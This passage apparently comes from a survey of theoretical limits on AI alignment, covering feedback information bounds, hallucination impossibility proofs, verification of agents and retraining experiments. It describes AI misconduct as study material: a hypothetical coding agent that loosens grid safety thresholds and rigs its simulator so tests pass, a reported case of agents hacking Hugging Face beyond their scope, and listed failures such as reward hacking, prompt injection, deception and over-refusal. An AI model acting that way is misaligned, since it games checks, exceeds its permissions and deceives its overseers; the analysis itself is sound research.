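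*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment: Why the Gap Always Wins* (Gaikwad, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than its mathematics supports. It considers two possible reward functions that differ only in a small share of situations, where labels lean slightly one way. The minimum loss shrinks exponentially with the number of labels. If those situations make up 5% of the total and labels lean 60 to 40, the minimum loss falls from 17% of the value at stake after 100 labels to 0.4% after 1,000.

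The proof assumes that labels lean in opposite directions under the two reward functions. Taken literally, however, Gaikwad's description of a choice between two actions implies that the labels lean the same way under both. In that case, a developer could not distinguish the reward functions with any number of labels and would need other evidence, such as a check by an expert.

### The proposed trilemma

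Labels are harder to interpret when they come from people who want different things. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, imagine a direct reply that labellers in San Francisco call helpful and labellers in Tokyo call harmful, because it breaks norms of politeness. They argue that no system trained on human feedback can have all three of the following properties:

- *Representativeness.* The system's estimate of how much people value its behaviour is within ε of the population's average.
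- *Tractability.* The data and computation needed grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.
- *Robustness.* The average value stays above an acceptable minimum with a probability of at least 1 − δ when conditions change, for example through hostile inputs, poisoned data or shifts in values over time.

For a global population, with ε below 0.01 and δ below 0.001, Sahoo and colleagues give a minimum on the order of 2ᵈ operations, where d is the number of context dimensions. With 50 yes-or-no features, that is about 10¹⁵ operations. They claim a proof in the abstract, but in the paper they label their statement of the trilemma informal and do not derive the bound. They also acknowledge relying on worst-case reasoning without empirical validation, so the trilemma is better treated as a conjecture than a theorem.

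The definitions are easier to satisfy than the argument implies. If 90 people value a behaviour at 1 and 10 value it at 0, an estimate of 0.9 is perfectly representative, even though the behaviour gives the 10 nothing they want. For values between 0 and 1, about 9,600 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average for one fixed behaviour to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that global representation needs 10 million to 100 million samples. Finding the best behaviour takes more data than measuring one, but nothing in the definition of representativeness makes the amount of data exponential.

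The exponential feedback requirement also assumes that what people want in one context reveals almost nothing about what they want in another. Developers cannot control whether this is true. If only pairs of the 50 features mattered, there would be 1,225 pairs to learn about instead of 10¹⁵ combinations. In Nayebi's bounds, a similar assumption makes a long list of values require much more communication.

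Developers can choose most of the rest: ε, δ, whose values count, which threats to guard against and how much to spend. Sahoo and colleagues suggest relaxing these demands. A developer could aim to represent about 30 values drawn from human rights instead of a million cultural preferences, or test 100 realistic scenarios instead of 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones. The developer of a medical diagnosis system might accept a much higher cost.

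They call current failures "computational necessities", but they also estimate that current systems have an ε of about 0.3, which leaves "vast room for improvement before hitting theoretical limits". They describe training on 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons from labellers with similar backgrounds. Where a wider pool of labellers would be affordable and would reduce the bias, the bias comes from training.

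### How precisely an objective must be specified

Even labels that agree may not contain enough information for a very capable agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes increase both its reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer can forbid tricks someone has thought of, but cannot list them all in advance.

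Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much information a safe objective must contain about what the designer wants:

information ≥ D/p.

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D compares the required level of safety with the result of maximising an arbitrary objective. It is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome.

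In a simplified case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, one in 1,000 is safe, and the designer wants a safe result 99% of the time. D is then about 9.8 bits. But the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the objective must in effect include a fallback for each of a million possibilities, which takes about 9.8 million bits. Conveying that much information through comparisons would require at least 9.8 million labels.

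Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for the coding agent, perhaps terabytes to specify one outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. A full description of an outcome might well take terabytes, but D depends on the share of outcomes that are safe. If one in 1,000 is safe, 10 bits are enough to pick out a safe one, however long its description. D reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. They may be, since most random sequences of commands and logs would be gibberish, but nobody has measured how rare they are.

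The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows the environment and finds the policy that scores highest.
- Which outcomes the agent can reach is unrelated to how good they are.
- The values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one is bad reveals nothing about any other.

The last assumption treats values as having no pattern to learn, like people's birthdays. A related theorem in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) shows that no finite sample is enough if the possible rewards allow every combination of answers on arbitrarily large sets of comparisons, but human values have more structure than that.

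Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value. They argue that this grouping would barely reduce the information needed, but their calculation assumes that an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none. If the outcomes in a group of 1,000 were attainable independently, the agent would be nearly 1,000 times more likely to reach at least one, and the minimum information needed would fall by nearly the same factor.

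Changing either of the first two assumptions also helps. If the designer could wait until the attainable outcomes were known, the simplified example would need about 10 bits instead of 9.8 million. Marklund and colleagues leave for future work the general case of updating an objective during use. They prove that, under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information can improve on an uninformed policy if the agent's optimisation is weak enough. Developers already restrain optimisation by penalising departures from the pretrained model and stopping training early.

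The result is therefore a fundamental limit on agents that meet all its assumptions, not on language models in general. As the paper notes, models with frozen parameters do not explicitly maximise an objective when they are used, though some researchers worry that they may behave as if they did.

### Richer forms of feedback

Some methods make better use of a one-bit label. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes a common approach in which people compare the outputs on which several reward models disagree most. If the models could already predict an answer with 99% confidence, the label would convey at most 0.08 bits, compared with up to one bit if they gave each answer a 50% chance. Choosing better questions does not raise the one-bit limit, and it does not help if labellers cannot see what distinguishes the replies.

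Each response can convey more information when people compare more than two items at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, in an expert evaluation of an interface for judging agents' behaviour, groupwise comparison produced 86.7% more preferences than pairwise comparison. Some preferences can be inferred from others, so the gain in information may be smaller. For example, ranking four replies yields six pairwise preferences but conveys at most 4.6 bits, because only 24 orders are possible.

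Written critiques widen the second stage of the channel much further. A 100-word critique contains about 600 bits, by a common rough estimate of one bit per character of English, though many of those bits concern wording and not values. This raises the channel's total capacity if the labeller noticed more than a button could express, but it doesn't help with errors the labeller missed.

Feedback can convey such errors only if developers improve the judgement itself, for example with tools that point out doubtful claims. Xing argues that methods for helping people oversee AI are useful to the extent that they increase people's attention to the comparisons that matter. Response times can also add information. In a data set of perceptual comparisons, Xing found that they indicated something about how large a difference was, which single labels did not.

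Written principles mainly make better use of the capacity of human feedback. A rule such as "Do not tell white lies" can be short because, like the pointer in the exchange over Nayebi's bounds, it relies on what the model learned in pretraining. Choosing between finished training runs is similar. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that picking one of eight runs conveys at most three bits, but notes that the choice can make a large difference to the score.

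The requirement that Marklund and colleagues derive also covers objectives based on a written constitution, if the other assumptions hold. Written principles also leave some cases open, such as whether "Do not tell white lies" allows an assistant to call a one-star cake "not amazing". The developer then has to add an example, a critique or more labels.

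## Arguments from computability and storage capacity

Language models would have mathematical limits even if developers could convey their wishes perfectly. Computability theory shows that no program can solve certain problems, and information theory shows that a finite model can store only a finite amount of information. Some researchers conclude from these results that language models will always state falsehoods, or that nobody can make them safe.

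### The diagonal argument

The argument from computability uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced to compare infinite sets. It has four steps:

1. List every possible model. A model is a program, and a program is a finite string of symbols, so the list can run from the shortest to the longest.
2. Number every possible input in the same way.
3. Define a task in which the correct answer to input *n* differs from the answer that model *n* gives.
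4. Choose any model. It has a number on the list, so it gives a wrong answer to the input with that number.

The table shows how such a list might begin. Each correct answer is the opposite of the bold answer above it.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
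| Model 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no | yes |

The fourth model on the list gets the first three inputs right and fails on the fourth. More training can't help, because the retrained model is another program on the list and fails on the input that matches its own position.

Mohsin and colleagues' printed proof doesn't establish their claim that every model fails on infinitely many inputs. It assigns input *k* to the model numbered *k* mod (*k* + 1), which is always *k*, so it guarantees only one failure per model. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove the claim in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They make the correct answer to input *n* different from the answers of the first *n* models, so model *k* fails on input *k* and every later input.

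Mohsin and colleagues also state that a program could compute the correct answers. If the list contained every model, that program would be on it and would have to give answers different from its own. Their statement can therefore hold only if the list is restricted, for example to models that answer within a certain time. A slower program outside the list could then do the task perfectly.

### How often the errors occur

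A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail on only a tiny fraction of them. For example, if inputs are numbered and a model fails only on those whose number is a power of two, it fails on 20 of the first million inputs and 30 of the first billion. The infinite number of failures therefore does not support the conclusion by Mohsin and colleagues that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

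Suzuki and colleagues construct a task in which model 21 fails on every input from the 21st onwards. How often users encounter these failures depends on what they ask. If half of all requests are input 1, a quarter are input 2, and so on, only about one request in a million is for the 21st input or a later one.

The task is also artificial, because its correct answers depend on what the listed models get wrong. The proof shows that such a task exists, but it doesn't show that tasks in medicine or law resemble it. The task allows only one correct answer for each input, so "I don't know" counts as a failure.

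The halting problem is a less contrived example of an impossible task. It is the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Mohsin and colleagues deduce that any model must give wrong answers for infinitely many programs. If a model gave wrong answers for only a thousand, someone could solve the halting problem by adding a table of the thousand correct answers.

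This proof is sound, but it requires the model to answer yes or no. A model could avoid ever being wrong by running the program for a million steps, then answering "yes" if it stops and "I don't know" if it doesn't. Mohsin and colleagues point out that users do ask whether a loop in their code will end. However, Turing's result rules out a single method that works for all programs, and many individual cases are easy, such as a loop that counts down from ten to zero.

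Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can make the probability of a hallucination as small as the developer likes, even on a task for which the diagonal argument guarantees infinitely many failures. Their result holds for any task and any mix of questions, under these conditions:

- The training examples contain correct answers.
- The questions in the examples come independently from the same distribution as the questions users will ask.
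- There are enough examples.
- To know in advance how many examples are enough, the developer also needs a limit on how often long questions occur.

The proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer and returns an empty reply to anything else. This program needs a huge amount of data because the number of possible questions grows exponentially with their length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues also show that every method needs exponentially many examples in the worst case, unless it can assume something about the task. They do not think real models need so much data, because human language has many patterns.

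Diagonalisation therefore does not explain the errors users see. Suzuki and colleagues attribute those errors to the data or the algorithm, but they do not show that developers have the resources to remove them, so some may reflect a resource limit.

False statements in the training data are a separate problem. Mohsin and colleagues estimate that 2% to 3% of claims in common web collections are false, and argue that this sets a minimum hallucination rate even with unlimited data. That minimum would apply to a model that repeated true and false claims in proportion to their frequency. But if 97 of 100 pages give the right date for a battle, a model that answers with the most common date will be right. Suzuki and colleagues note that their result essentially still holds if the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable. Widespread misconceptions are harder to avoid because the false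 version may be more common.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) describes the diagonal results as existence proofs that give no estimate of how much failure to expect. Majumdar instead measures how much of the uncertainty about the right output a prompt can resolve. If the output has ten bits of uncertainty and the prompt resolves six, the ceiling is 60%. Of the other four bits, perhaps three could come from a document, which Majumdar calls resolvable, and one depends on the reader's taste, which Majumdar calls subjective. A bad answer about a friend's cake could involve both kinds, because the model may not know how the friend takes criticism, and people who do know may still disagree about how blunt to be.

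### What a model can store

A model that occupies *c* bits can be in at most 2ᶜ different states, so it cannot always store the correct answers to more than *c* unrelated yes-or-no questions. If it has only half a bit per question, it will get at least 11% of them wrong on average, even with the best possible compression. A model that memorised half of the answers and guessed the rest would get 25% wrong on average.

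*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models store by training them on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculating how many bits are saved by using the trained model to compress the data. This saving grew with the amount of data until the model reached its capacity, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

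Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li obtained with invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits for small transformers trained on random labels. The table applies all three estimates to a trillion-parameter model.

| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Total capacity in bits | In gigabytes |
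|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 0.78 trillion | 98 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 2 trillion | 250 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.6 trillion | 450 |

These totals are extrapolated from capacity estimates that Morris and colleagues tabulate for models with at most 6.9 million parameters. The total in the last row therefore depends on storage continuing to grow in proportion to parameter count up to a model more than 100,000 times larger.

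The day and month of a birthday take about 8.5 bits, so birthdays for eight billion people would take 68 billion bits, or about 2% of the highest estimate and 9% of the lowest. The model would also need some capacity to tell people with the same name apart. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A very large model might therefore have room for most of the facts that users ask about, but those facts would have to appear often enough in training for the model to learn them.

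The storage limit is real, but it is a resource limit, because a larger model or an external database can hold more. It differs from the singleton bound, which concerns facts that never appeared in the training data and that no amount of storage would supply.

Mohsin and colleagues also argue that learning arbitrary facts takes a prohibitive number of examples. For *m* unrelated yes-or-no facts, an error tolerance of ε and a probability δ of missing that tolerance, they claim a minimum on the order of (*m*/ε²) × log(*m*/δ) examples. They derive this minimum from a formula for how many examples are enough, but such a formula cannot show how many are necessary. With a million equally common facts and no incorrect examples, about 17 million random examples have a 95% chance of including every fact at least once, and a model that memorised them would make no errors. For the same 95% chance and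 an error tolerance of 1%, the claimed minimum is about 170 billion examples, if the unstated constant is one.

Mohsin and colleagues establish that every model fails on some possible task, that no model can answer the halting problem in every case, and that finite models cannot store unlimited arbitrary facts. To explain ordinary errors with these results, they also need to assume that ordinary questions resemble these hard cases and that the model has to answer all of them.

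### Claims that safety is impossible

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, applies similar reasoning to safety and concludes that machine learning cannot produce perfectly safe AI. Yao starts from four assumptions:

- Advanced systems are flexible enough to give any pattern of answers to a large set of inputs.
- A system is safe only if someone proves that it will not cause a catastrophe on any possible input.
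- A larger alignment error never lowers the risk of catastrophe.
- As systems become more capable, society's tolerance for error shrinks towards zero.

The second assumption is very demanding. Even commercial aviation would not qualify as safe under this definition. Yao describes it as humanity's best safety-critical system, with a reliability of about six nines, or one failure in a million.

Yao then gives five arguments, which differ in how much they prove.

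| Claim | What Yao establishes | What Yao assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models are infinitely rare | The boundary between safe and unsafe models is thin | The whole safe region is equally thin |
| Nobody can verify safety efficiently | Some systems are hard to check on every input | Useful systems are as hard to check as the worst ones |
| Disasters are too rare to learn from | Random sampling rarely finds rare events | A model must see real disasters to learn to avoid them |
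| Safety rules exceed a model's storage | A finite model has finite storage | The rules are too numerous and unrelated to fit |
| Training for capability makes models less safe | A possible reason for a conflict | The conflict is general |

The claim that safe policies are infinitely rare conflicts with Yao's own simulation. Yao sampled 50,000 random linear policies and found that 186 of them (0.372%, or about one in 270) had a hazard probability below 1%. If safe policies were infinitely rare, random sampling would almost surely have found none.

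The proof about verification uses a standard method. It starts with a logical formula with many yes-or-no variables and builds a system that acts safely exactly when the formula is true. The system is safe on every input only if the formula is always true, and nobody knows a fast way to check that for all formulas. Yao extends the result to systems that may fail occasionally, but only if the tolerated failure rate is below the smallest possible nonzero rate. With 100 variables and equally likely inputs, that is about one in 10³⁰. Yao expects society to demand a failure rate of one in a billion, which is far less strict. By the 3/*n* rule, about three billion trials without a failure would establish that rate.

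The claim about rare disasters is right about sampling, but its assumption about learning is doubtful. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and a model can read accounts of accidents or learn from less serious mistakes. Yao argues more generally that developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules, and that a model can learn a rule only from examples that cover it completely. Misra and Mahowald's experiment is a small counterexample, because their models learned much of a grammatical construction from training text with every known example removed. The result shows that complete coverage is not always necessary, though it does not show that models will generalise safely.

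In the argument about storage, Yao does not estimate how much information safety rules contain. A 100-word rule, like a 100-word critique, contains about 600 bits. At that size, 1% of a capacity of 3.6 trillion bits would hold 60 million rules, and 1% of the lowest estimate in the table would hold 13 million. Many rules also overlap. For example, laws against theft in different countries have much in common, so a model that already stores one needs less information to store the next. Elsewhere in the paper, Yao calls safety "a highly compressible concept".

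If every situation needed its own unrelated verdict, the rules would exceed the available storage. Yao notes that even "avoid harm" applies in countless contexts, but people apply it without memorising a verdict for each. The harder problem is applying a short rule correctly in an unfamiliar case, and storage capacity does not measure that ability.

Yao defends focusing on worst cases by arguing that a capable system searches for edge cases instead of encountering them at random. This is a good reason not to rely on average error rates, but the proof must concern failures that an attacker or the system itself could find and use. A proof that some formula is hard to check does not establish that a deployed system contains such a failure.

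In a sequel, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), Yao claims that every useful model must have catastrophic failures throughout its inputs. Much of the argument treats a sudden change in output as a catastrophe, but harm also depends on what the output does. A bank's software, for example, should change its answer sharply when a balance falls below zero. Sudden changes can still be dangerous when tiny, irrelevant edits to the input trigger them.

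### Checking for ever and checking for a limited time

In the paper on corrigible agents, Nayebi proves that no program can correctly determine for every agent whether it will ever misbehave. For any program, Nayebi constructs an agent that runs it and misbehaves if and only if the program halts. A checker that worked for every such agent would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. This result doesn't cover the very different question of whether an agent will misbehave in its next 10,000 steps.

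The theorem concerns arbitrary agents, such as one whose values a hacker has overwritten. A developer may still be able to prove something about a particular agent, for example that an agent that can only read files and cannot change its permissions will never delete a backup.

Undecidability also requires unlimited memory. If an agent and its environment together have 100 bits of memory and nothing happens by chance, they must return to an earlier state within 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) steps and then repeat the same cycle. A checker could in principle stop at that point, so the practical obstacle for real systems is the amount of computation that checking requires.

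Limiting the number of steps makes checking much easier. If nothing happens by chance, a tester can run the agent once for 10,000 steps and see what it does. Otherwise, the tester can repeat the run. About 3,000 runs without a failure, or 30 million steps, would rule out a failure probability above one in 1,000 per run with 95% confidence.

Nayebi claims a stronger result for limited periods, that a randomised program can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of misbehaviour is exactly zero (Proposition 5). Nayebi adds that the check can protect privacy, so a company could get a verdict without revealing its model's weights or its users' logs.

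Requiring the probability of misbehaviour to be exactly zero causes a problem, because an agent that misbehaves on one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely inputs will pass any feasible number of random tests. A program that reliably caught such agents could also check the formulas in Yao's proof quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The proposition therefore seems to need another condition, for example that the probability is either zero or above a known threshold. Repeated runs are then enough to tell the two cases apart.

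Nayebi lists three practical responses to undecidability, which are to allow only agents of a kind that can be checked, to accept statistical guarantees, or to rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict the kinds of agent they build and favours the other two. Checks over a limited period are suitable for thousands of tokens, about the length of current red-team tests, but do not cover what an agent does afterwards. A developer could pause a long-running agent at the end of each checked period and test it again from its new state, but would have to repeat the work each time.

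### Whether alignment is solvable or sufficient

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, combines many of these limits into a broader argument. Großmann makes three claims:

- *Alignment is not well defined.* People's values differ, conflict and change over time, and AI systems may influence how they change.
- *Alignment is not solvable.* Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation.
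- *Alignment is not sufficient.* Systems that each meet their targets can still cause harm when they interact with one another and with society.

For the second claim, Großmann cites proofs that verification is intractable or undecidable and that no efficient filter can distinguish some harmful prompts from harmless ones. Großmann also points to training methods that optimise imperfect substitutes for what people want and knowledge that has both useful and harmful applications.

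Großmann acknowledges that the verification results are worst-case and that developers can achieve narrow goals under restricted conditions. "Not solvable" therefore means here that no general guarantee is available, which is a much weaker claim than saying that developers cannot make a particular system safe enough for a particular use.

The third claim relies partly on feedback loops. If police patrol an area more heavily, they observe more crime there, and a prediction system trained on those observations may send still more police. Großmann also cites experiments in which groups of AI agents behaved worse than individual agents, but notes that none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The experiments therefore do not show that perfectly aligned agents would also behave worse in groups.

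Großmann answers several objections:

| Objection | Großmann's reply |
|---|---|
| A fair process can choose principles for AI without finding one correct set of values | People must then define a fair process |
| Developers can balance conflicting goals without resolving the conflict | They must keep making value judgements to do so |
| A formal verifier can prove safety from a model of the world and a specification | The guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification |
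| Approximate alignment is good enough | This is true for many uses, but rare failures can accumulate and spread |
| AI is a normal technology whose effects depend on people and institutions | Institutions also adapt to AI, which can create new risks |
| Alignment only needs to prevent catastrophes | Nobody can identify every route to catastrophe in advance |

The reply about approximate alignment matters most for practical decisions and does not depend on undecidability. Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on how often people use the system, how much harm each failure does and whether one failure causes others. A system can make a million bad film recommendations without much harm, but a single agent that copies itself to other computers might cause a disaster.

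Großmann also mentions a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's investigation, one agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Judging by what it wrote, the agent recognised that it was about to exceed that scope, so neither a lack of storage nor an undecidable problem explains its choice to continue.

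## What changing the training does to the failures

A theorem can rule out some explanations of a failure, but only an experiment can show what training contributes. A developer who suspects that a reward causes a model to tell white lies can train the model with a different reward and count the lies again. A lower count is easy to misread, because the model may only have learned to pass the test or started avoiding the questions it used to answer with lies.

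### How to attribute a failure

A convincing experiment has four parts:

1. *Change one training choice and hold the model fixed.* Both versions should start from the same weights and get the same amount of training. Comparing GPT-5.5 with Claude does not meet this condition.
2. *Test on unseen cases.* The cases should differ from the training data in subject or format, so that a model that has learned only surface features will fail.
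3. *Check that the failure has not moved.* A model can stop giving dangerous instructions by refusing every request, or stop flattering people by contradicting them even when they are right.
4. *Compare what remains with a computed bound.* Without one, nobody can tell how many of the remaining failures are avoidable.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions wrongly, whether or not they resemble its training data. After a change of reward, it gets 15% of the familiar questions and 25% of the unfamiliar ones wrong, and it refuses no more often than before. The new reward has removed 15 of the original 40 percentage points of error on unfamiliar questions. If a theorem shows that no model can get below 10% on those questions, the limit accounts for another 10 points. The remaining 15 might disappear with better data or more computation, but the experiment cannot show which.

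If a change in training removes a failure, that shows the failure was avoidable but doesn't establish its cause. For example, a model may have learned to tell white lies from polite people's writing in its pretraining data. A new reward would then correct a habit that the old reward did not create. A change that doesn't help is even less informative, because a different change might work.

Few experiments include all four parts. The comparison of outcome rewards with process supervision, for example, lacked a computed bound.

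### The best reward that training can reach

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2026) derives such a bound for a common kind of post-training. The bound is the highest average reward a model can reach while staying within a given distance of the base model, here meaning the model before reward training. Developers limit this distance so that the model keeps its general abilities.

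The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each reply, take the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the base model, then average over the new model's replies. Training maximises the average reward minus λ times this distance, so a smaller λ lets the model move further. The best possible model gives reply *y*, with reward *r*(*y*), a probability of

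P(*y*) ∝ P_base(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/λ).

Suppose the base model gives a good answer 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the good answer and 0 for anything else. If λ is about 0.217, the exponential multiplies the good answer's weight by 100. The ratio of its weight to that of all other answers is then 100 to 99, so its probability rises from 1% to 100/199, or about 50%. The distance from the base model is 1.6. Halving λ squares the multiplier to 10,000, which raises the probability to 99% and the distance to 4.5.

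An answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever the multiplier, and a very small probability is almost as hard to raise. Raising an answer from one in a trillion to 50% requires a distance of about 13, more than either test below reached. A developer who wants such an answer can first fine-tune the model on examples of it, which changes the base. The bound therefore limits reward training from a given base, not language models themselves.

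Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derive a formula for the gain in average reward, which equals λ times the sum of two KL divergences, one in each direction. In the example with a multiplier of 100, λ is 0.217 and the divergences are 1.63 and 0.64, so the gain is 0.49, which is the rise from 1% to 50%. An equivalent formula uses only the base model's replies and their rewards, so a developer can estimate the limit before training. About 1,000 replies per prompt were enough in most cases.

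Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured three methods against this limit. Best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged, generates N replies to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods that change the model's weights. In the safety test, a 7-billion-parameter model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. In the summarisation test, a 1-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts. The table gives the largest gain in reward over the distances tested, with its share of the limit in brackets.

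| Method | Safety | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 (75%) | 0.187 (48%) |

The PPO figure for summarisation leaves out two noisier runs, which reached 0.214 and 0.212.

All three methods used the same base model and rewards on each test, so reinforcement learning must have fallen 23% to 52% short of the limit because of the training method and its settings. On the safety test, PPO's gain ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 when only settings such as the learning rate changed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried 13 combinations of settings for each method on this test and 15 on the other, so a wider search might narrow the gap further.

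Best-of-N reaches the limit but requires a lot of computation. In the example with a 1% chance of a good answer, the model has to generate 69 replies to every new question for a 50% chance that at least one is good. In the tests, N went up to 10,000. A developer can therefore either use this extra computation for every question or train a model once and accept a lower reward.

These figures measure the score from a reward model, which may be wrong about what people want. If it overrates a flattering reply by one point, the error multiplies that reply's weight by 2.7 when λ is 1 and by 148 when λ is 0.2. Training harder on a faulty reward can therefore make a model worse, which is how Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain reward hacking. They prove that averaging *n* reward models scales the harm by 1/√*n*, so 100 models would cut it to about a tenth. But this holds only if the models' errors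 cancel out on average. If every reward model learned from labellers who like flattery, the average will still overrate flattering replies.

Preference data can also leave a value trade-off undecided. Suppose people compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Their choices rank the replies within each group but don't show when a model should refuse. A reward model could add ten points to every refusal and fit the data equally well. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest also recording how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Asking people to compare some refusals with helpful answers would supply the missing information directly, so excessive refusals with this cause come from training.

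### Ten failures that retraining reduced

In an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures by changing how models were trained. The models being trained were small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
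| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's stated belief instead of the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in a disguised form |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it has shown it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied document does not support |
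| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, and shared their results. The rules barred them from using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

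Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured success by how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

(new score − original score)/(1 − original score).

A model that improves from 60% to 80% closes half of its gap to 100%. The researchers measured each failure with three to five tests and combined the results with a geometric mean. Closing 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another counts as closing 40%, and a method that leaves even one test unimproved scores zero overall.

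The agents found methods that improved the scores for all ten failures. The top-ranked method for each also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains remained when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In a separate check, another model held conversations designed to provoke each failure, and the retrained models did better in almost every case.

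Most of the failures became less common but did not disappear. For sycophancy, the best method closed only 26.4% of the gap. For deception, the best method closed 82%. In the provoked conversations, however, the method chosen for that check improved the deception score only from 7.5 to 5.7, on a scale where 1 is safest and 10 is worst. The prompt injection score improved much more, from 8.7 to 2.1. Each best method was selected from many noisy results, so its score on the original tests overstates its real effect, which the unseen tests measure more reliably.

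Using several tests was essential. In one experiment, the agents could see their score on only one prompt-injection test. They closed 70.9% of the gap on that test but only 2.0% on a second, and the model got worse on a third. Similarly, three teams each worked on a single jailbreak test, and their methods had little average effect on the tests they had not worked on.

### Side effects and the choice of training objective

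The retrained models became worse at following detailed instructions. Scores on IFEval, which checks requirements such as the format of a reply, fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. No single drop was conclusive, but ten independent scores would all fall by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The method aimed at reward hacking also lowered the score on school mathematics by 10 points. The study rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but with only 200 or 300 questions per test, it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Its check therefore rules out a collapse but not a smaller loss, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge.

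Some methods replaced one failure with another by making the model refuse too many harmless requests. In the most extreme case, the model complied with only 6% of them. On one jailbreak test, the methods the researchers rejected for this reason closed 95.2% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 43.1%. Without the check on refusals, the rejected methods would have looked like the best in the study.

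To find out which part of a method mattered, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let the agents work on sycophancy again under different restrictions, using the same 2-billion-parameter model each time. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers.

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5% |
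| The same, plus training to match a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

Training a model to match a frozen copy of itself can teach it to answer a user who is pressing for agreement the way the copy answers a neutral question. Adding this objective accounted for about two thirds of the difference between 4.5% and 26.4%, while more freedom over the data had no clear effect. Each result comes from a single run on one failure, sycophancy, and the researchers did not repeat the unseen tests for these versions. The results show what reduced the sycophancy but don't explain how the model acquired it.

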